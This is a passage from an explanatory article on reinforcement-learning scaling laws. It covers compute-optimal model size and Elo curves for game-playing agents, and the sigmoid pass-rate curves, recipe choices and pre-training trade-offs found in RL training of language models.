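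Running the game also uses compute. If simulating each interaction takes as much compute as running a model with N_e parameters, the total compute is proportional to (N + N_e) × E. A model that uses much less compute than the game saves little on each interaction and needs many more of them. Hilton and colleagues conclude that using such a small model is usually wasteful when training from scratch.

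Intrinsic performance cannot predict how many points an agent will gain from more compute. A frontier agent's intrinsic performance equals its compute by definition, so ten times the compute gives ten times the intrinsic performance. Converting intrinsic performance into points requires an agent that has already reached that level.

### Ratings from wins and losses

In two-player games researchers can use Elo ratings, which chess players also use. The difference between two players' ratings determines the expected score of a match, with a draw counting as half a win:

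expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's lead in rating points. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) point out that a rating is the logarithm of an underlying playing strength. An Elo curve that looks log-linear, rising c points with each tenfold increase in compute, therefore corresponds to a power law in strength with exponent c/400.

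Andy Jones had found such curves in 2021 by training agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, in which an agent learns by playing against itself and chooses its moves with a look-ahead search guided by a neural network. On boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, ratings rose by a constant amount per tenfold increase in compute until play was near perfect. Neumann and Gros calculate a strength exponent of about 1.3 from this data, which corresponds to about 520 Elo points per tenfold increase. The rating reached with a fixed amount of compute also fell predictably as the board grew, so one could predict results on larger boards from runs on smaller ones.

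Jones also measured the tradeoff between training compute and test-time compute. An AlphaZero agent plays better if it searches further before each move, but this uses more test-time compute. At a constant rating, an agent with ten times the training compute needed about 15 times less test-time compute, until the search was down to a single step. If a developer has used T compute on training and expects to use U at test time, training ten times as much adds 9T and saves 14/15 of U. This reduces total compute when U is more than about 9.6 times T. Language-model developers over-train small models by the same reasoning, but here the extra training replaces search.

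The Hex rate may not hold elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* covers several techniques for trading training compute for inference compute or the reverse, and the amounts that can be exchanged vary by technique and domain. Neumann and Gros found a related limit in Connect Four when they gave fully trained agents of different sizes the same test-time compute per move, so the smallest could search up to 100 times as many steps as the largest. Ratings rose with size at first and then stopped following the trend, and this happened at a smaller size when agents had less compute per move.

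In their main study, Neumann and Gros asked Chinchilla's question directly. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four, which offers at most 7 moves per turn, and on Pentago, which offers up to 288. They trained each configuration six times and calculated ratings from matches within pools of 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. With enough training, strength grew with model size N as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. Among the best agents at each level of compute C, it grew as C^0.55 in both games. Because both laws describe the same agents, the best model size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. Neumann and Gros report an exponent of 0.63 for Pentago. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.2 times as large and trains on 2.4 times the experience.

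The best agents at each budget stopped training well before their ratings levelled off. The training curves of DeepMind's original AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero were flat for a long stretch at the end, and Neumann and Gros calculate that those programs might have done better with networks up to 100 times larger. This calculation depends on a law from two small games, and they leave open whether it holds for chess and Go. They also warn that better-tuned settings could change their exponents, as happened to the 2020 estimate for language models.

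### When agents reuse their experience

AlphaZero and the agents Hilton and colleagues studied produce new experience as they train. In value-based RL, the agent estimates the future reward of each possible action and can learn from the same stored experience many times. The developer therefore chooses the number of updates per interaction, σ, as well as the model size and the amount of experience.

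*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found a power law for the best σ at a given budget. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, extended that work to model size, using simulated robots. Their compute is proportional to σ × N × D, where D is the number of interactions needed to reach a target return:

D = D_min + (a_J/σ)^α_J + (b_J/N)^β_J

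The constants are specific to each task and performance target. Extra updates and extra parameters each reduce the experience needed, but neither can reduce it below a minimum, D_min. For a given amount of experience, one combination of σ (updates per step of experience) and N (number of parameters) uses the least compute.

Fu and colleagues tested network widths from 256 to 4,096 and 1 to 8 updates per interaction. Over four tasks, the formula's average error was 10.0% on the settings used to fit it, 14.9% on settings between them and 18.0% on settings beyond them. Enlarging only the model required 11% more experience on average than the recommended combination, and increasing only the updates required 26% more. The best balance differed from task to task, and many combinations did almost equally well. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a larger model and slightly more updates.

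They did not try to extrapolate return either, which they describe as arbitrary and hard to predict. They expressed the best settings as a function of a budget that combines compute with the cost of collecting experience. A developer can use this result to decide how to spend a larger budget, but not to predict the return.

### DeepMind's study of StarPilot and Craftax

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the score as well as the best split, then tested their predictions on larger runs. They used two games, StarPilot and Craftax. Craftax has nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies, and a player must explore, craft tools, build and fight over thousands of steps. *Craftax* (2024), which introduced the game, reported that existing RL algorithms could not solve it.

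The agents learned with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. One output of the network, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, predicts future reward. When an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely. Zheng and colleagues measured model size as M, the number of FLOP used in training per frame, so total training compute C is exactly M × D, where D is the number of frames. They varied the width of each network and kept its depth fixed.

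They began with the training settings, since badly chosen settings had distorted earlier scaling studies. They tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes (here, the number of frames per update) on four model sizes, at budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP. As the compute budget C increased, the best batch size grew as C^0.39 in StarPilot and C^0.26 in Craftax, while the best learning rate changed little. To test these laws, they fitted them without the 10^17 runs and used them to choose settings for that budget. In StarPilot the predicted settings gave a return of 32.02, against 32.3 for the best settings in the search. In Craftax the returns were 63.46 and 64.76.

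With the settings fixed by these laws, they built isoFLOP profiles (runs with equal compute and different model sizes) at six budgets from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP, with ten runs for every size. They then fitted a power law to the best sizes:

- StarPilot: best M ∝ C^0.44
- Craftax: best M ∝ C^0.43

Since D = C/M, the best number of frames grows as C^0.56 and C^0.57. With ten times the compute, the best model is 10^0.43 ≈ 2.7 times as large and is trained on 10^0.57 ≈ 3.7 times as much experience. With a hundred times the compute, it is about 7 times as large and is trained on about 14 times as much experience.

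This is close to Chinchilla's near-equal growth, though experience grows modestly faster than model size. It is below the 0.54 to 0.65 that Hilton and colleagues measured on StarPilot. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate set of agents for each budget and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run, which avoids the shortcut that worried Hilton and colleagues. The algorithm, network and performance measure also differed, so the schedule may not fully explain the difference in results.

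### Elo for a single player

StarPilot and Craftax are single-player games, so Zheng and colleagues created matches by comparing agents' returns on the same levels. They reserved 1,024 generated levels for testing and had every agent play all of them. In each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level wins it, and a tie counts as half a win. For example, an agent that scores higher than another on 700 levels and ties on 48 has a win rate of 724/1,024, or 70.7%, which corresponds to a lead of 153 Elo points. They fitted Elo ratings to the win rates of all pairs and set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero.

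In the ratings, winning a level by 1 point counts as much as winning it by 10, so a large bonus in the game's scoring cannot create a jump. The best ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and by 224 in Craftax, so an agent with ten times the compute of another outscores it on about 80% of the levels in StarPilot and 78% in Craftax. Log-linear laws in mean return did worse. In StarPilot the law fitted the smaller runs but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the smaller runs.

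Zheng and colleagues fitted the laws for model size and rating on runs up to 10^17 FLOP and compared the predictions with results at 10^18. They then trained one model size per game at 10^19, a hundred times the largest budget in the fit.

| Prediction and result | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Best size at 10^18 FLOP, predicted (million FLOP per frame) | 485 | 27.3 |
| Best size at 10^18 FLOP, measured | 369 | 26.5 |
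| Best Elo at 10^18 FLOP, predicted | 1,151.5 | 2,043.0 |
| Best Elo at 10^18 FLOP, measured | 1,110.7 | 2,087.5 |
| Elo at 10^19 FLOP, predicted | 1,392.5 | 2,266.8 |
| Elo at 10^19 FLOP, measured | 1,312.3 | 2,185.9 |

The predicted model size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax. The 31% error lowered the rating by only 8 Elo points because, like a language model's loss, it changes slowly near the best size.

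The rating law was less accurate at 10^19 FLOP, where its predictions were about 80 points too high in both games. An agent with the predicted rating would outscore the real one on 61% of levels. Between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, agents of the recommended size gained about 210 points in StarPilot, where the law predicted 241, and about 123 in Craftax, where it predicted 224. The curve may be starting to flatten, or the recommended size may have been wrong at 10^19 FLOP, where Zheng and colleagues tested no other size. One budget per game is too little to tell these explanations apart.

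The Craftax agent trained at 10^19 FLOP reached 54.0% of the maximum reward. Zheng and colleagues give 20.6% for the previous best published agent, a 2024 system by Gautier Hamon, while *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports 18% for the same system. The new agent learned from 135 billion frames and the old one from 4 billion, so even a badly divided budget of 10^19 FLOP might have beaten the old record. The measurements at 10^18 FLOP, which compare many model sizes at equal compute, are better evidence that the recommended split is good.

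Elo has weaknesses too. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rating describes an agent only relative to the others in its league, so you can't tell from a rating of 2,186 how many floors an agent can clear. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove that Elo can misjudge players even in some simple games where the stronger player is always clear. Elo also can't represent cycles. Suppose that on three levels agent A scores 3, 2 and 1, agent B scores 2, 1 and 3, and agent C scores 1, 3 and 2. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three levels. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), adding near-copies of an agent to the league can also distort ratings. A league with ten runs of every configuration contains many near-copies. The accurate predictions at 10^18 FLOP suggest that these problems were small here,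 but they could matter more in games with several distinct strategies.

### When the smaller model wins

The Craftax law does not account for results at smaller budgets, where more compute sometimes favoured a smaller model. Zheng and colleagues compared two model sizes between 3 × 10^13 and 10^15 FLOP. The larger model did better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller one at 3 × 10^14, and the larger one again at 10^15.

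Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the cause is a rule of the game. The player must defeat at least eight enemies on most floors to unlock the way down, but on the first floor the way down is always open, so fighting there is optional, though it earns reward. The dungeon entrance is hard to reach because it lies inside a mountain, and the agent learns to fight before it learns to get there. When it learns to enter the dungeon, it stops fighting.

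At that point the agent is replacing one skill with another. It can reuse the capacity it had devoted to fighting, so a larger model has little advantage. The smaller model performs better because it uses less compute per frame and can train on more of the game with the same total compute. Later, when the agent has to add skills without dropping old ones, a larger model helps again.

The agents' achievements are consistent with this account. Up to 10^14 FLOP, agents of both sizes rarely entered the dungeon and improved mainly at fighting. At 3 × 10^14 FLOP, they entered it and avoided fights. Zheng and colleagues did not test the account directly by changing the rule and retraining the agents.

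They connect the pattern to ray interference, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) described in *Ray Interference*. An agent's behaviour determines what data it sees next, so getting better at one skill can reduce its chances to learn another. The agent then learns one skill at a time, with plateaus in between, even when learning several at once would be better. Language models don't have this problem in pre-training because their training text doesn't change in response to the model.

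The exception also shows how much a scaling law depends on the range of budgets tested. The isoFLOP profiles began at 10^15 FLOP, above the crossover, and Zheng and colleagues excluded the 10^14 runs from the Craftax fit for the training settings. A researcher with measurements only at 10^14 and 3 × 10^14 FLOP would conclude that the best size shrinks as compute grows. The fitted law does not rule out another crossover above 10^19 FLOP, which could happen if a deeper floor again rewards dropping an old skill for a new one.

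A more lasting failure occurred in two board games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero agents on Checkers and Oware, an African seed-capturing game. Ratings rose with model size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents with other training settings got higher ratings. In both games the board empties as play goes on, so many matches end in the same few positions, which make up a large share of the training data. The largest Oware agents predicted the outcomes of these endings better than smaller agents did, but they predicted openings worse, having learned them early in training and then forgotten them. Openings matter far more because a simple search can handle an almost empty board. Neumann and Gros present forgetting as a likely cause of the falling ratings, but removing all the late positions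 from training did not fix the problem.

For these reasons Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law applies to every environment. The best split depends on how a game's rules and rewards interact with what the agent has already learned, and another algorithm might respond differently to the same game. They tested only A2C, leaving value-based and planning agents to future work.

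## What curve does reinforcement learning of a language model follow?

As a language model of fixed size receives more RL compute, its pass rate follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute and flattens towards a ceiling. The main evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Unlike the game-playing agents of the previous section, which began RL with random parameters, these language models were already pre-trained, so their curve starts at the pass rate the model already has and shows only what RL adds.

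### How the study measured the curve

Most of the runs used one model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 32 billion tokens of written-out reasoning, counting repeats. They then trained it with RL on Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 random problems to measure the pass rate and trained on the rest.

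Each update used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. An attempt could contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning followed by about 2,000 tokens of solution. A run used 80 chips, of which 64 generated attempts and 16 updated the model. The researchers measured the pass rate on the held-out problems every 100 updates, and each measurement is one point on the curve.

After a short warm-up, the learning rate stayed constant, unlike in the Chinchilla runs, where it declined. The pass rate at 50,000 GPU-hours is therefore the same whether or not the run continues, so a single run gives the whole curve of pass rate against GPU-hours.

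Khatri and colleagues ran their experiments in three rounds. They first changed one feature at a time in a simple baseline, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or longer where training stayed stable. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid the choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they tried the recipe with larger batches, longer answers and a larger model, for up to 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek also used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though on an older type of chip.

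### The formula and a worked example

The fitted curve is

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL.
- R0 is the pass rate at the start of RL.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B is the steepness of the climb.

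The total gain available is A − R0, and the model has made a fraction 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B) of that gain after C GPU-hours. This fraction is one half when C equals C_mid, whatever the value of B. It reaches 90% when (C_mid/C)^B falls to 1/9, at C = 9^(1/B) × C_mid. That is nine times the midpoint compute for B = 1 and three times for B = 2.

For the 8-billion-parameter model with a large batch of 2,048 attempts per update, the fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. At 50,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 0.218, and 0.218^1.70 is 0.075, so the model has made 1/1.075, or 93%, of its total gain. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of compute. Its last column assumes a starting pass rate of 30%, a round number for illustration.

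| GPU-hours of RL | (C_mid/C)^B | Share of total gain | Pass rate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.77 | 21% | 37.2% |
| 10,909 | 1.00 | 50% | 47.3% |
| 25,000 | 0.244 | 80% | 57.7% |
| 50,000 | 0.075 | 93% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.023 | 98% | 63.7% |
| 200,000 (extrapolated) | 0.007 | 99% | 64.3% |

The first 25,000 GPU-hours produce 80% of the gain, and the next 75,000 produce 17%. Another 100,000 would add about half a percentage point.

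The formula describes later training better than early training. An S-shaped curve starts slowly, but Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate rose quickly and almost in a straight line during roughly the first pass through the problems, which took about 1,500 GPU-hours. They left that stage out of most of their fits.

### What the recipe contains

ScaleRL combines techniques that other researchers had published. Several of them address a slight difference between the model that generates an attempt and the model that learns from it. The trainers may have updated the parameters between the two steps, and the chips that generate attempts run different software from the chips used for learning.

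One remedy is to train on attempts from a more recent version of the model. In the older arrangement, the writing chips produce a large stock of attempts and the training chips then make several updates from it, so the last updates use attempts from an outdated model. ScaleRL uses PipelineRL, in which the writing chips work continuously and switch to each new version of the model as soon as it is ready, even in the middle of an attempt. The training chips wait if they get eight updates ahead. The chips spend less time idle, so the curve climbs faster, because the study measures compute in GPU-hours.

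Another part is the loss function, the rule that turns scores into parameter changes. To correct for changes in the model, the rule uses the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. A token whose probability rose from 2% to 3% has a ratio of 1.5. Very large ratios make training unstable, so all the common methods limit them.

DAPO, a widely used method, stops reinforcing a token in a successful attempt once its ratio passes a limit such as 1.26, so the token in the example would get no further push. CISPO, which the developers of the MiniMax-M1 model introduced, instead caps the ratio and keeps reinforcing the token. With a cap of 4, the token in the example keeps its full weight of 1.5, and a token with a ratio of 10 gets a weight of 4. The article *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* explains why this is preferable. Words such as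 "wait", which a model uses when it starts to reconsider its reasoning, are rare at first and become much more probable after one update. DAPO therefore soon stops reinforcing them, while CISPO continues.

Numerical precision also affects the ratio. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can store 20.0 and 20.125 but nothing in between. If the writing software computes a token's score as 20.06 and the training software computes 20.07, BF16 rounds the first to 20.0 and the second to 20.125. The model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential, so that gap changes the token's odds by 13%, although the model has learned nothing. ScaleRL computes the scores in the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, which are only about two millionths apart near 20. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) also traces the mismatch to rounding in BF16, but proposes using a finer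 16-bit format for the whole model.

The remaining parts are simpler:

- The update weights tokens equally within each problem. If it averaged over each attempt first, a token in a 10,000-token attempt would count a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token attempt.
- It scales the scores by their spread over the whole batch instead of the spread for each problem.
- It leaves out problems on which all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, because including them in the average only makes the update smaller.
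- It permanently drops any problem that the model has solved in at least 90% of its attempts.
- If an attempt runs too long, the software inserts a sentence telling the model that its time is up, and the model then has to give its answer.

### Which choices moved the ceiling

Several of these choices raised the fitted ceiling in the first round of experiments, but undoing them one at a time in the second round left it almost unchanged.

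| Choice in ScaleRL | Alternative | Effect of adding it to the baseline | Effect of undoing it in the finished recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISPO loss | DAPO loss | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower climb |
| 32-bit final layer | Lower precision | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little change |
| PipelineRL | Alternate between writing and updating | Similar ceiling, much faster climb | Similar ceiling, slower climb |
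| Equal weight for tokens within a problem | Equal weight for attempts | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Leaving out all-right and all-wrong problems | Keep them | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Scaling scores over the batch | Scale them for each problem | Little change | Similar ceiling |
| Dropping nearly solved problems | Keep them | Higher ceiling | No published run |
| Time-limit sentence | Penalty for long answers | Already in the baseline | Similar ceiling |

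To decide which differences in the fitted ceiling were meaningful, Khatri and colleagues trained the finished recipe three times. The ceiling varied by at most 0.015, so they treated gaps of less than 0.02 as noise. The ceilings in the second round all fell within that margin.

To compare speed, they set every run's ceiling to the same average value and fitted the steepness, B, again. B was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO. If the midpoints were equal, the DAPO run would need about 16% more compute than the CISPO run to reach 90% of its gain.

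The most likely explanation for the vanishing differences is that several choices fix the same fault. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its attempts hit the length limit without an answer. Better precision made the ratios more accurate, and CISPO made training less sensitive to inaccurate ones, so either one alone helped the baseline a great deal. When one choice is removed from the finished recipe, the others compensate for it. The low ceilings in the first round may therefore reflect where training began to break down more than what the model could have learned.

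DAPO's sensitivity to its settings supports the same conclusion. Khatri and colleagues found that raising the upper limit on DAPO's ratio from 1.26 to 1.27 lowered the fitted ceiling from 0.530 to 0.480. CISPO performed almost identically with caps of 4, 5 and 8. A third method, GSPO, which computes one ratio for the whole attempt, matched CISPO for much of training and was also robust to its settings. But some GSPO runs collapsed suddenly, and on a larger model restarting from an earlier version did not help. DAPO can thus reach about the same ceiling as CISPO, but only with careful tuning.

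Redundant parts may still matter in other circumstances. Undoing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but the larger model scaled better with the fix.

These results make it hard to sort choices permanently into those that set the ceiling and those that set the speed. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) says that loss design and numerical precision mainly change efficiency, while choices such as the data, the quality of the answer checker, the context length and the model's architecture can change the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' conference slides list loss design and precision under "higher asymptote". The first-round runs support the slides and the second-round runs support the primer, because the effect of each choice depends on the rest of the recipe.

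The claim on the same slides that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling follows from the formula, since A does not depend on C. But a fitted ceiling is a prediction, and the first-round runs were short and sometimes unstable, so their ceilings are less certain than the 0.02 margin suggests. In the chess-puzzle experiments of Shen and colleagues, only the 20-million-parameter models had enough data to determine a sigmoidal fit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted sigmoidal and log-linear curves to RL runs and found that how well they predicted later performance varied with the mix of training problems and the subject tested.

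Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with their own versions of four recipes, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax, on the same 8-billion-parameter model. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61. The DeepSeek-style run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, again as more attempts hit the length limit. The Qwen-style version left out a step of the original because that step ran slowly on the team's software. Since all four were imitations in a new setting, the comparison is evidence about training methods on this model and does not rank the companies' own systems.

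### Larger batches and longer answers

Two changes in training scale did raise the finished recipe's ceiling by more than the margin of error. These are the fitted values for the third round, whose standard run used 768 attempts per update, 16 attempts per problem and answers of up to about 14,000 tokens.

| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
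| 512 attempts per update | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 attempts per update | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 8 attempts per problem | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| 24 attempts per problem | 0.590 | 2.22 | 3,054 |
| 32 attempts per problem | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |
| Mathematics and code together, mathematics score | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| Mathematics and code together, code score | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 |
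| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Both the larger batch and the longer answers raised the ceiling by 3.5 percentage points and moved the midpoint to more than four times as many GPU-hours. The delay matters when choosing a recipe from short runs. The pass rates below come from the fitted curves for two batch sizes, again assuming the model starts at 30%.

| GPU-hours of RL | 768 attempts per update | 2,048 attempts per update |
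|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54% | 37% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 38,000 | 61% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A developer who compared the two batch sizes at 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller one, which falls behind after about 38,000. The crossing point comes at about 30,000 GPU-hours if the model starts at a 40% pass rate and about 51,000 if it starts at 10%. Fitting a curve helps with this choice because it can show, before the slower run takes the lead, that the slower run is heading for a higher ceiling.

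Longer answers probably raise the ceiling because some problems need more reasoning than the shorter limit allows. They also use more compute per attempt, which slows early progress per GPU-hour.

Changing how a fixed batch was split between problems and attempts had little effect on the ceiling. The ceilings for 16, 24 and 32 attempts per problem were within the margin of error of each other. The ceiling for 8 attempts was 0.025 below the standard run's, just outside the margin of error.

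In the run that mixed mathematics and code, the mathematics score approached nearly the same ceiling as in the run on mathematics alone. The code score had a steepness of 1.09, so it needed about 7.5 times its midpoint compute to make 90% of its gain, compared with about 3 times for the standard run. The code score's ceiling of 0.615 comes from a different set of test problems, so we can't compare it with the mathematics ceiling to tell whether the model was better at code.

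Batch size also affected results outside the training collection. With small batches, scores on other tests stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out Polaris problems continued to rise. The larger batch scored higher throughout on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A run can therefore stop improving on the problems a developer cares about before its fitted curve flattens.

### Predicting the longest runs

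The longest run used the large batch and lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the early stage, and extrapolated it over the second half. The measured pass rates followed the prediction closely. A power law fitted to the same stretch did worse and predicted a ceiling of 100%.

This is a good test of whether training stays stable and the pass rate levels off, but a weak test of the curve's shape. By the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its gain when the prediction began. The remaining 50,000 GPU-hours added 4.7% of the gain, which is at most about 3 percentage points even if the model had started from zero. The prediction would have been far wrong only if the pass rate had started climbing again or the run had collapsed.

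The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, was a harder test. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. The researchers fitted its curve on the first 16,000 GPU-hours and followed it to about 45,000, nearly three times as far. Over that range the fitted curve rises from 90% to 98% of the total gain, which is up to 5.7 percentage points, and the measurements again matched it.

Scout's ceiling of 0.71 is 10 points above the 8-billion-parameter model's standard run and 6.5 points above its best run. Scout also passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The problems themselves did not set the smaller model's limit, since Scout trained on the same collection and solved more of them. The comparison does not establish how the ceiling changes with parameter count, because it covers only two models, which differ in architecture as well as size.

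### What a ceiling belongs to

Khatri and colleagues say their formula is valid for a fixed model and fixed training data. The ceiling of 0.645 is the predicted limit for one 8-billion-parameter model, trained with one recipe on one collection of mathematics problems and tested on problems from the same collection. The limit changes if any of these change, and it is 0.71 for Scout and 0.61 for the smaller batch. The 0.645 figure is therefore not a general limit on what RL can do for language models.

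These experiments are also limited because more compute meant more passes over the same problems. The 100,000-hour run made 2,048 attempts per update, with 16 attempts per problem, so each update covered 128 problems. Over 7,400 updates that comes to about 950,000 problems counting repeats, or 18 passes through the roughly 52,000 available. The harder problems got more passes than that, because the recipe drops problems the model has nearly solved.

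This may account for some of the flattening. As training continues, the recipe removes the easy problems, and problems the model never solves give it no signal, so progress depends on a shrinking group in between. Using extra compute to add new problems of suitable difficulty might raise the ceiling, but no run in the study varied the supply of mathematics problems, so the size of this effect is unknown.

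Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) raises the same concern. Its author's team had found that an 8-billion-parameter model could learn to solve most problems in collections like Polaris just by imitating worked solutions, so stronger models may need harder problems. The article calls for other groups to reproduce the curves on different data.

It also points out that the RL curve has a different use from the Chinchilla laws. A developer who already has a model can use the curve to decide which training method deserves a much longer run, but cannot yet use it to choose a starting model.

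*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the formula to a related kind of training, in which a model practises proving theorems on problems it sets itself. The paper measures compute as the number of attempts generated, and the curve describes the share of the training theorems the model has proved so far. When the researchers refitted the curve without the last 10% to 30% of the data, or without a random half of the points, the fitted ceiling moved by 1.1%. They treat differences between methods smaller than this with caution, and they use the ceiling to supplement the results of long runs.

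## How do model size, pre-training and sampling change the return to reinforcement learning?

Researchers have found several partial allocation rules for language-model RL, but none as general as Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so one compute budget covered all of a model's training. With RL, the developer has to divide compute between pre-training and RL, and then decide how to spread RL attempts across problems and updates. Three studies have each varied some of these choices and held the others fixed.

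### Model size

For *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, Tan, Geng and colleagues trained 63 models with RL on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They started from seven sizes of the open model family Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They measured the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 held-out problems and fitted

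log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

where C is RL compute. Under this power law, ten times the compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−k). The slope k depends on the number of parameters N:

k(N) = K_max/(1 + N_0/N)

K_max is the slope that very large models approach, and N_0 is the size at which a model has half that slope. For the base models, K_max was 0.135 and N_0 was 13.1 billion parameters. The table applies these values and adds the models' pass rates after RL.

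| Parameters | Slope k | Ten times the compute multiplies failures by | Pass rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 0.99 | 7.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 0.90 | 33.8% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 0.80 | 54.0% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 0.77 | 60.7% |
| Unlimited | 0.135 | 0.73 | – |

Larger models started out better and also improved faster for the same RL compute. The only exception was at small budgets, where the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one because the same compute let it train on more than twice as many tokens. Chinchilla's trade-off between model size and amount of training therefore appeared only between the two largest models.

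This comparison leaves out the compute used for pre-training. If all seven models had been pre-trained on the same text, the largest would have taken 144 times as much compute to pre-train as the smallest. The result therefore helps a developer choose among models that are already pre-trained, but not decide which size to pre-train.

When fitted on models with up to 32 billion parameters, the formula closely predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. The early steps of a run also predicted the rest. The formula fitted four Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters as well, though with a K_max of only 0.089. Tan and colleagues give no formula for E(N), so they can predict how fast a new model size improves better than they can predict its starting level. Their power law has no ceiling, but in an appendix they fitted the same data about equally well with an S-shaped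 curve that flattens at a level set by model size. Their runs therefore do not contradict the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found, which were also higher for a larger model.

The gains were mostly confined to mathematics. Pass rates rose on other mathematics tests, barely changed on programming and science questions, and, for the larger models, fell on logic puzzles. With the total amount of training fixed, using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference, but using each one 100 times caused overfitting.

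### Pre-training

Shen and colleagues also varied the pre-training, which they could do because their models only play chess. They pre-trained on records of human games, fine-tuned on written-out lines of play, and then ran RL on puzzles, where an attempt succeeds only if every move is right. The RL runs started from 36 pre-trained models, in four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters and with different amounts of pre-training.

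They fitted a law for the pass rate R after RL:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

Here L is the pre-training loss, D is the number of pre-training tokens and C_RL is the RL compute in FLOP. The function f gives the pass rate at 10^20 FLOP of RL, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The fitted f is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L)

By this formula, a model with a pre-training loss of 0.50 reaches a pass rate of 24% after RL, and one with a loss of 0.45 reaches 43%. The losses are low because the chess vocabulary has only 81 tokens.

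Pre-training also affects how quickly RL improves a model. In refits that left out one model size at a time, ten times as many pre-training tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4. The ceiling of an RL curve depends on how much pre-training a model has had as well as on its size. Among the 20-million-parameter models, the fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and rose as the pre-training loss fell.

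Shen and colleagues then combined this law with a Chinchilla formula refitted to chess. For each total compute budget, they searched about 400 ways of dividing it and picked the one with the highest predicted pass rate. The best share for RL rose with the budget, from about 20% where the best model had 50 million parameters to about 28% where it had 680 million. The best split of the remaining pre-training compute between parameters and tokens was roughly what the refitted Chinchilla formula recommends.

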